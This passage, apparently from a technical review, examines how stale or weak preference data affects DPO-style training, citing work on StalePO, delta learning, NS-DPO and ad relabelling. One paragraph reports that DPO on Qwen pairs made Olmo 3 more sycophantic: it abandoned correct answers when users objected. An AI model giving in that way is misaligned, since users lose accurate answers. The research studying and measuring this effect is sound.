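$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

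APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits preferred responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both, the rejected one more, and is meant for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. After each of 18 passes over the data, they tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

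| Preferred response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's, usually from a weaker model | UltraFeedback's | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The better of two answers from Llama | The worse of the two | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo's light revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

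*Average change in score over the 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.*

With UltraFeedback's weaker responses, making the preferred response less likely worked better than making it more likely, and with GPT-4-turbo's revisions the reverse was true. On a second set of questions, UltraFeedback's stored pairs raised the average score under all three objectives, by 2.9 points for DPO, 1.3 for APO-zero and 3.5 for APO-down. So the weak responses didn't reliably harm a model trained with DPO, perhaps because DPO made the preferred responses more likely only early in training and less likely afterwards.

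The bottom row of the table shows why a dataset can't be judged by its preferred responses alone. The preferred responses in that row were the strongest on average, yet DPO did worst with them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between two answers written independently by different models, since DPO can use any of those differences to widen the margin.

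### Corrections of an older translation system

Amazon's translation service has a similar problem with human feedback. When it moves to a stronger model, its existing feedback consists of people's corrections to the previous system's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) uses each correction as the preferred response and the old system's raw output as the rejected one. The paper calls such preferences stale, and defines a dataset as stale if, in a sizeable share of examples, the preferred response is better than the current model's own response on a few aspects of quality and worse on all the others.

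People who correct a translation keep much of its wording. The translation edit rate is roughly the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by the text's length. Across 24,220 English-to-Hindi segments, it averaged 0.426 between the corrections and the old output, and 0.517 between the corrections and the output of the new model, GPT-OSS 120B. The corrections were closer to the old system's output in 55% of segments and closer to the new model's in 24%. So the corrections inherited the old system's phrasing, but these figures don't measure whether they were worse, and the paper gives no quality scores for them.

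StalePO combines three existing ideas in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w - \tilde r_l) + \lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big)$$

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\Big(\log\rho_\theta(y) + \alpha\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

The first part is APO-down. At the first update, it makes the old output less likely and has no direct effect on the likelihood of the correction. As the margin between the two grows, it also starts to make the correction less likely.

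The second part is an anchor, a penalty that applies only if $y_b$, a translation GPT-OSS wrote before training, becomes less likely than it was then. This protects the model's own answer while probability moves away from both stored translations.

The third part is the sum inside $\tilde r$. It compares the old and new models' next-token distributions at every position $t$, so changes at one position can't cancel changes at another. It is meant to let training correct a few words without disturbing the rest of the sentence.

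For Hindi, a classifier selected 24,000 corrections that modernized the style or fixed punctuation. For Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 unfiltered corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked 5,000 test segments per language on seven aspects of quality, including terminology, company style, accuracy and fluency.

| Method | Style | Accuracy | Fluency | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
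| Imitating the corrections | +2.0 | +1.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| DPO with token-level term | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-down with anchor | +15.4 | −6.4 | +16.9 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | −5.4 | +16.5 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, human raters | +15.9 | −3.5 | +37.3 | +13.8 |

*Change in the share of English-to-Hindi segments that pass, in percentage points, from Dhaipule and colleagues. Human raters checked 2,000 segments.*

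For Turkish, StalePO raised the share of segments passing every check by 4.6 points, while DPO changed it by −0.2.

DPO on the old corrections didn't improve the model in either language, but it did almost no harm, and the model stayed better than the old system. Imitation affected fluency more, but it reduced the share of segments with correct terminology by 3.3 points.

The results only partly support Dhaipule and colleagues' conclusion that all three parts are necessary. APO-down with an anchor already achieved half of StalePO's gain, and they didn't test the anchor and the token-level term together without the downward push. Each result also comes from a single training run.

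Style improved, but accuracy fell because the model sometimes simplified text that it should have translated more fully. Human raters attributed most of the loss to short untranslated passages that they judged minor errors. Mistranslations and omissions hardly changed.

The old corrections also distorted evaluation. BLEU, a standard score for translation, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference text. With the corrections as references, the untrained model scored 37.4, DPO 39.1 and imitation 45.8. StalePO scored lowest, at 36.4, although it had passed the most checks. For example, the company's style guide requires the English word "enter" to be written in Hindi script, but the corrections use a formal Hindi word, so BLEU penalizes a translation that follows the guide.

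The researchers acknowledge that they have no human ratings for Turkish and that company policy prevented them from publishing absolute pass rates. They say StalePO can't help if the new model's output is already better than the corrections in every respect, and they advise against using it when the corrections are better throughout. They also didn't compare StalePO with regeneration, which they consider impractical at their volume. But they could have used their automatic judge to label pairs of GPT-OSS's own translations, and that comparison would have shown how much of the possible gain StalePO captures.

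### How good the preferred response has to be

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* approaches the problem from the side of the data. Suppose the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

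This holds whether or not the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model generated the rejected responses, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model has the same output distribution as the source of the preferred responses. The researchers take this as a sign that the quality of those responses limits what DPO can achieve.

The experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the preferred response from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected response had less effect: the score moved only between 33.6 and 36.5 when the preferred response was always the best.

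Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, whereas a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

Training doubled the model's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 even when the second-worst responses were used as the preferred ones. But training on similar pairs from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, cut its score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5.

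Kim, Bai and colleagues started from the same model and replaced only the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, each with the highest-scoring of several samples from that model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with a baseline trained on the original pairs. They then repeated the replacement with samples from the new policy and trained again, and the win rate against the same baseline rose to 58.6%. The first gain is small, and the second includes the effect of extra training. The new responses were also on-policy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their quality from the effect of using the model's own samples.

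A developer could try the opposite half-measure, which is to keep the old preferred responses and sample only the rejected ones from the current model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that this nearly turns DPO into imitation. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair is close to one half, and the gradient is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

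The second average is zero for any model that samples from its own distribution, because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves the gradient for imitating the preferred responses, plus a smaller term that acts as a KL penalty. In a test with UltraFeedback's best responses, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for plain imitation.

Training the model towards the preferred responses is harmless when they are good, but when they are worse than the model's own answers, every update moves it towards worse answers. In that case, this training is the most direct way the old data influence the model.

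### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model, so the preferred response does not set a strict limit on how good the model can become. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that rivalled or beat Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained two Llama models on the rest.

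| Model | Before training | After imitating the preferred responses | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

*Average score on eight benchmarks, from Geng and colleagues.*

Imitation made both models' answers more like the weaker responses, while DPO on the same data improved both models slightly. Geng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the difference, or delta, between the two responses in each pair, which a model can extrapolate to become better than either response.

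In an artificial test, Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels cut it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned to use more headings rather than three, so the mechanism that lets a model surpass its data can also push a harmless preference to an absurd extreme.

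Geng and colleagues then tried this on the full training recipe of Tülu 3. The original recipe collects answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them. They kept the prompts but used no judge, and always labeled Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as preferred over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Their version raised the average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

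However, Qwen 2.5 3B isn't really weaker than Tülu, the model being trained. Its average was 57.5, and it scored twice as high as Tülu in competition mathematics. Pairs that rank Qwen 2.5 1.5B's responses above the 0.5B version's are a better test, because the 1.5B model's average was only 45.8. Training on those pairs still raised Tülu's average to 59.3. Tülu improved even on skills at which the 1.5B model was far worse. In school mathematics, for example, Tülu's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, while the 1.5B model scored 66.2.

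Relabelling the 3B and 1.5B pairs with GPT-4o brought no overall benefit. Its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale and then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses helped until they were as good as the trained model's own, but added little after that. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which used the same starting checkpoint. The choice of benchmark explains part of the apparent conflict. When the preferred responses in that study improved while the gap stayed large and constant, AlpacaEval scores rose by 8.7 points, but scores on the other three reported benchmarks rose by only 0.7 to 3.1.

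Tülu got worse when it was trained on either of two sets of preference pairs, both made up of excellent responses. Qwen's 72B model generated the preferred responses in both sets, and its 32B model generated the rejected ones in one set and its 14B model in the other. Training made Tülu less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers.

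### Why a difference can teach more than either answer

In the formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the trained model depends on the ratio of $\pi_w$ to $\pi_l$, so preference pairs can improve a model even when both responses come from sources much worse than it. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. The source of the preferred responses writes the good answer 20% of the time, the source of the rejected responses 10%, and the model before training 60%. The ratio is 2 for the good answer and 0.89 for the bad one. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the model's rate of good answers from 60% to 77%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to almost 100%.

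Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier, where the truth, the student and both teachers are directions in a space with many dimensions. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student improves if

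$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap between the student's errors and the teachers' difference})$$

In many dimensions, independent errors rarely align, so the overlap is usually small. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The left side shrinks as the student improves, so the same weak pair helps a stronger model less. The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which may not hold for language models trained on similar text.

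### Side effects of a fixed pair of models

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the idea for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes taking responses that no longer helped when used alone for further training and pairing them with worse ones. The preference data for the 7-billion-parameter chat version contain 125,000 pairs with a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs use answers from 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 cover longer conversations. Olmo 3 relies on a large difference in quality, but it doesn't test whether weak preferred responses are enough, because Qwen3-32B is much larger than the model being trained.

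If DPO learns the ratio between two sources, it will learn every difference between them, including those unrelated to quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 gave a correct answer and then abandoned it when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage. Training on only the Qwen pairs raised it to 35%, and swapping their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

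The dataset contains no clear example of giving in to objections, so a judge who rescored its response pairs one at a time would have nothing obvious to correct. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the trained model's rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$).

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe the same problem for style. If the preferred model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

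$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, checking for bullet points gives the right label 75% of the time. More data from the same two models can't remove this shortcut. Pairs from many models can weaken it, because the bullet points won't always be in the preferred response.

Their results for delta learning were much less favourable than those of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the original data's performance with OLMo 2 7B. With OLMo 2 1B, judged pairs from many models raised the average score by 4.8 points, while pairs from two models lowered it by 0.1 on average. One possible reason is that some of the new pairs came from two models far stronger than the student, such as Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B, much like the Qwen pairings that made Tülu worse. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge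 improved the average result for three of four other students, though it remained well below the result with judged data.

### Why plain DPO gained nothing from the translations

The translation study and the delta learning experiments differ in many ways, so it is unclear why their results differ. Filtering is unlikely to be the reason, because DPO gained nothing from either the filtered Hindi corrections or the unfiltered Turkish ones.

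The size of the difference may matter more. Dhaipule and colleagues don't report how much better the corrections were than the old output, so the improvement can't be compared with the 0.55-point threshold. But a correction keeps much of the original sentence, while answers from two separate models differ throughout. A model can still learn a great deal from small edits if the training objective is suitable. In the APO experiments, the best result came from training on GPT-4-turbo's light revisions with APO-zero, not DPO.

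The pairs also came from different sources. Tülu's came from two small Qwen models, and Tülu probably still made some of the mistakes that distinguished one from the other. GPT-OSS 120B's came from an old translation system, and the model may no longer make many of that system's mistakes, in which case learning to avoid them gains little. Geng and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when the preferred responses came from a model much weaker than Tülu, which then gained 2.1 points instead of 6.2.

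DPO may also have changed the translation model too little. Every method used the same learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights. DPO moved the BLEU score by less than 2 points, compared with more than 8 for imitation. A higher learning rate might have helped the model learn more from the corrections, or it might have done more damage.

Rescoring with a current judge would probably not have fixed the DPO run. The judge would presumably still score most corrections higher than the raw outputs they corrected, so the labels would be nearly the same.

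## When the labels reflect an old judge or old preferences

Rescoring is more useful when the standard for judging responses has changed. A developer may have switched reward models, gained users with different tastes, or rewritten the judge's instructions, as Guo and colleagues did with their AI judge. A current judge would then reject some of the responses that the stored labels mark as preferred.

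### Old and new labels in one dataset

Suppose that 80% of judges preferred response A to response B when a developer collected a dataset, and that 30% prefer A now. Let $p$ be the share of labels in favour of A, and let $m$ be the margin between the two implicit rewards. The average DPO loss on this comparison is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. The log-ratio margin at that point is

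$$\log\rho_\theta(A) - \log\rho_\theta(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the old labels give a target of +13.9, at which A is about a million times more likely relative to B than under the reference policy. The new labels give −8.5, at which B is about 4,800 times more likely relative to A than under the reference policy.

A developer who simply pools the two sets of labels gets a target somewhere in between.

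| Share of labels that are new | Share of all labels preferring A | Target log-ratio margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +13.9 |
| 25% | 67.5% | +7.3 |
| 50% | 55% | +2.0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 42.5% | −3.0 |
| 90% | 35% | −6.2 |
| 100% | 30% | −8.5 |

*Targets for DPO on pooled labels when β is 0.1.*

With equal numbers of old and new labels, the target still favours A, although 70% of current judges prefer B. New labels have to make up more than 60% of the total before the target favours B, because the old majority for A was larger than the new majority for B. Even when 90% of the labels are new, the target's preference for B is about a quarter weaker than that of current judges.

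The developer could also keep every label and give the old ones less weight. With two batches of equal size and a weight of $w$ on the old one, the target favours B only if

$$w\,(0.8 - 0.5) < 0.5 - 0.3$$

so $w$ must be below two thirds. At one third the target is −3.0, the same as with 75% new labels.

Datasets usually have one label per pair, and the network combines evidence from similar pairs. The calculation therefore applies better to a whole type of comparison, such as long answers against short ones, than to a single pair. Real training runs also stop well before they reach such targets.

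The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. If a model already matches the current judges, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.3 and the new labels no longer move it on average. The old labels give a slope of −0.5, so training on them moves the model back towards A and an out-of-date target. Collecting more responses under the old standard wouldn't help.

Random mistakes in the labels have a milder effect. If a quarter of the old labels were flipped at random, the 80% majority for A would look like 65%, and the target would shrink from +13.9 to +6.2. It would not change sign unless more than half the labels were wrong. The same 25% disagreement with a new judge could come from labels that are somewhat noisy everywhere, which weakens the signal, or from labels that are completely reversed on a quarter of the topics, which trains the model in the wrong direction on those topics.

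### Rescoring five public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored labels in five public datasets with scores from one reward model, FsfairX, which rated both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, and two general mixtures called TuluDPO and ORPO), the stored preferred response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Scores and labels disagreed less often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy for any judge to spot.

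It appears that a new judge would reverse between a fifth and a third of the labels, but there are several reasons to doubt that their age is the cause.

The first is that the reward model and most of the datasets date from 2024, so the reward model hardly represents a later standard. UltraFeedback came out in 2023, and its agreement rate was similar to those of the newer general datasets.

Djuhera and colleagues offer other explanations. Some pairs contain two nearly identical responses, so the original choice may have been arbitrary. In HelpSteer, most differences in reward between paired responses were close to zero. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, and HelpSteer's come from a simple average of several ratings. Either method can disagree with a specialized reward model.

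The reward model also makes mistakes. If every pair had a correct order, and the original judge and the reward model each found it 85% of the time, independently, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. That is in the middle of the observed range, so mistakes alone could produce this level of agreement without any change in standards. The researchers found broadly similar results with a second reward model, which makes it less likely that FsfairX is unusual. However, two reward models can share biases.

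The datasets were still useful despite their conflicting labels. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset, and every dataset raised the average score on 14 benchmarks. Code-Preference-Pairs, which had the fewest conflicts, improved Llama the least.

They then used the scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources. For the first version, they kept a pair only if the prompt was well written and not trivially easy, the reward model ranked the two responses in the stored order, and the preferred response scored fairly high. They also removed duplicates. This version did poorly on coding and following instructions, so they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 more with prompts that called for information or reasoning.

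| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix with more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

*Average score on 14 benchmarks, from Djuhera and colleagues.*

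The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, with 30% fewer pairs. However, the first version, which already removed the conflicting labels, improved on TuluDPO by only 0.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, and scored slightly below it on two of the other six models. The pairs added for the final version brought another 1.9 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen. The balance of tasks therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as removing suspect labels. In separate tests, filtering by reward alone was not enough, and neither was filtering by prompt quality or by task.

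UltraMix also drops the conflicting pairs instead of reversing their labels. Dropping them is safer if the conflicts are noise, since it only makes the dataset smaller. If the standard has changed, those pairs are the most informative in the dataset, and a developer who drops them loses the evidence of what changed.

### A judge that changes partway through

A simulation can make labels go out of date on purpose. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the hidden reward depends on time as well as on the prompt and response. They then discount each pair by its age:

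$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_{w,i}) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step at which someone labelled pair $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label's weight halves about every 13 or 14 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO. The method is called non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO.

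Their theorem bounds how much current reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. The error has two parts. One comes from having too few labels that count, and it grows as the discount gets steeper. The other comes from old labels that no longer hold, and it shrinks as the discount gets steeper. For policies that depend on $d$ features in the simple way that Kim and colleagues also assumed, a balance between the two is

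$$1-\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}} \qquad\text{which gives a loss of order}\qquad d\,\sqrt{B}\;n^{-1/4}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $B$ is the total distance that the true feature weights move over the whole period. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual bounds for preferences that don't change.

The developer needs to know $B$, or at least an upper limit on it. The guarantee also requires that preferences eventually change more slowly. If they keep changing at a constant rate while data arrive at a constant rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as the dataset grows. The theorem assumes good coverage as well, so it doesn't deal with stored responses that the current model would never write.

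For the main experiment, Son and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and spread them at random over 100 time steps. A reward model called PairRM labelled the early pairs, and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later pairs and the 500 test pairs. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. They trained Llama 2 7B with $\gamma = 0.95$.

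The formula for the weights shows how much the discount could help in each case.

| Change of judge | Share of pairs with current labels | Share of total weight on current labels |
|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 50% | 93% |
| Step 66 | 35% | 84% |
| Step 81 | 20% | 65% |

*Effect of a discount of 0.95 per step over 100 steps.*

If the two judges disagree on every pair and the change comes at step 81, four fifths of the labels are wrong by the current standard. Ordinary DPO will then learn mostly the old order, while the discounted version, with a discount of 0.95, puts about two thirds of its weight on the new labels. That would only just be enough in the example with A and B, where the new labels need more than 60% of the weight.

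Two further datasets included other kinds of change. In one, the labels followed survey answers on global issues and shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. In the other, the labels for prompts about harmful requests were based first on a helpfulness score and later on a safety score.

| Dataset | How the labels changed | Accuracy on current preferences |
|---|---|---|
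| Survey questions | gradually, from one country's opinions to another's | about 55% with DPO, above 60% with NS-DPO |
| UltraFeedback | suddenly, with up to 70% of pairs affected | about the same with both |
| UltraFeedback | suddenly, with more than 70% of pairs affected | above 50% with NS-DPO, which led by more the later the change |
| Harmful requests | suddenly, with 70% to 90% of pairs affected | higher with NS-DPO, especially after a late change |
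| Harmful requests | gradually | over 10 points higher with NS-DPO |

*How DPO and NS-DPO ranked test pairs, from Son and colleagues.*

The lead reached 20 points when the change was large and late. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model might learn how opinions had changed, made little difference. When opinions did not change, NS-DPO matched DPO, so the discount seems to do little harm in that setting. This is slightly surprising, since a discount of 0.95 gives 10,000 pairs the statistical weight of about 3,900 equally weighted ones. The dataset was probably larger than the task required.

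These results support discounting when most preferences have reversed, which is an extreme case. On UltraFeedback, discounting did not help until more than 70% of pairs were affected. In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, a different judge disagreed with only 20% to 30% of the stored labels. At that rate, ordinary DPO would probably do about as well as the discounted version, unless the reversals were concentrated in a few topics.

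The discount also requires a date for every label. In the sudden-change tests on harmful requests, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer often won't know. But a rough guess may be enough, since the method worked with any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97 in a small synthetic test. That test also compared the discount with a sliding window, which discards every label older than a fixed age. With the right length, the window eventually did about as well, but it learned more slowly and was more sensitive to a wrong length.

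Accuracy here means how often the policy's implicit reward ranked the two stored test responses correctly. Nobody graded new text from the trained models. Tang and colleagues found that policies which rank pairs more accurately don't reliably write better answers, so a 20-point lead in ranking accuracy may bring a much smaller improvement in the answers themselves.

A developer who still has the current judge could rescore the whole dataset. In this simulation, ArmoRM would label all 10,000 pairs. The researchers built the dataset with no change this way, and ordinary DPO needed no discount on it. Rescoring keeps the full value of every pair, while discounting loses much of that value and still leaves some weight on the wrong labels. Discounting makes more sense when the current judge is a population of people and the budget covers only a modest number of new labels.

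*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the concern that a static dataset misrepresents users whose preferences differ by region, group or period. Distributionally robust training optimizes for the worst case among datasets that differ moderately from the training data. This suits a developer who expects a change but doesn't know its direction, but it wastes information if recent labels already show that direction.

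### Asking the same people again

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people change their minds, which neither the audit nor the simulation examined. The researchers repeatedly asked the same participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight attributes, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life expectancy gained from the transplant.

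Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of them who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

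On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient, and less so when the attributes were evenly split. People who weighed more attributes or took longer to decide changed their answers more often.

These figures provide a baseline for the audit. If a person's answers are independent draws and 20% of them differ from that person's usual answer, two answers to the same question will disagree up to 32% of the time. If 6% differ, the limit is about 11%. So asking the same person again within two weeks could overturn about as many labels as FsfairX did. These numbers may not carry over to comparing chatbot answers, which is a very different task from kidney allocation. Even so, a developer who rescores a dataset should first measure how often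 the new judge disagrees with itself.

Noise and real change affect predictions differently over time. A model trained on someone's early answers will get worse at predicting later ones if the person's views are changing, but if the answers are merely noisy, it will predict next week's as well as tomorrow's.

Keswani and colleagues looked for this in two ways. They first fitted a simple model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how well the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the coefficient is negative, and so is the conclusion drawn from it.)

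The researchers also divided participants by how consistent their answers were and how much their fitted models changed. The largest group, with 153 people, was unstable on both measures, and another 147 people were stable on both. For each participant, the researchers trained a neural network with a Bradley-Terry loss on one session and tested it on all later ones.

When the network was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, its error rate for the 153 unstable participants rose with the number of questions since training. After training on session 2, the trend was in the same direction but just short of statistical significance. The increase was smaller for the other participants. In a separate test, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one, even though the training and test answers came from the same period.

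So most of the difficulty with unstable participants was present from the start, and time added to it. The evidence for this added error is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers picked out the people whose models changed most from session to session, so early models were likely to predict those people's later answers badly.

Deciding which answers a model should learn from is harder. Two of the groups relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their last answers the best guide, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their first answers better. The choices alone can't show which happened, and Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons. NS-DPO always gives the last answers the most weight, which would be right only in the first case.

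Two weeks is also short compared with the years over which developers reuse public datasets. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods, but they didn't measure them. The participants were not medical professionals, who might have more settled views.

### When the rules change

A new rule makes certain labels wrong on a known date, whereas people's tastes may drift slowly and unevenly. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with such a rule change at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that screens advertisements against a growing list of rules. Recent additions forbid advertisements that exploit parents' anxiety about school results or people's anxiety about their looks. Tencent has a huge archive of advertisements labelled before these rules, so many of the "compliant" labels are now wrong, and people have checked only a few advertisements against the new rules.

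ARGUS relabels the archive in three stages:

1. The system trains a model on the small checked set together with a selection from the archive, so that it gets a rough idea of the new rules.
2. When the model's view conflicts with an old label, a "prosecutor" argues that the advertisement breaks the rules and a "defender" argues that it doesn't. A third model, the "umpire", looks up the text of the rules and decides. Its decision corrects the label and serves as a reward for further training.
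3. The system then searches for advertisements that are labelled compliant but that the model finds suspicious. A "skeptic" joins the debate over these borderline cases.

One advertisement promised to teach six years of elementary mathematics in 15 days. The prosecutor called this a false claim that plays on parents' fears, while the defender called it a figure of speech for efficient learning. The umpire ruled against the advertisement because its promises of a shortcut and guaranteed admission fell under the new rule on tutoring. Ji and colleagues report that the full system clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on both company and public data.

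The judge is still a language model, and here it both writes the labels and supplies the reward. If it misreads a new rule, the same mistake will appear throughout the archive, and the trained model will learn it. The small checked set is the main protection against this.

Relabelling also solves more of the problem in advertising than it would in preference training. A screening model judges advertisements that other people write, so an old advertisement with a correct new label is the kind of example it needs. A chatbot has to write its own responses, and in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, even perfect labels on stored responses didn't make up for the lack of fresh responses.

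Preference pairs are also harder to repair because each label combines every consideration in a single choice. The advertisements, by contrast, have a separate label for each rule, so adding a rule leaves the old labels valid. If a labeller preferred one answer because it was more accurate and another because it was more cautious, and the rule about caution then changes, a developer can't tell from the labels which of the two to revisit. A developer who stored the reasons, or separate scores for each criterion, could rescore only the affected pairs.

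The second difference is that both replies in a pair may break a new rule. Suppose a developer decides that its assistant must not invent excuses for users, and both stored replies to the student with the late assignment invent one. DPO then trains the model to make one forbidden reply more likely relative to the other, whichever one a current judge picks.

### Reasons to keep old labels

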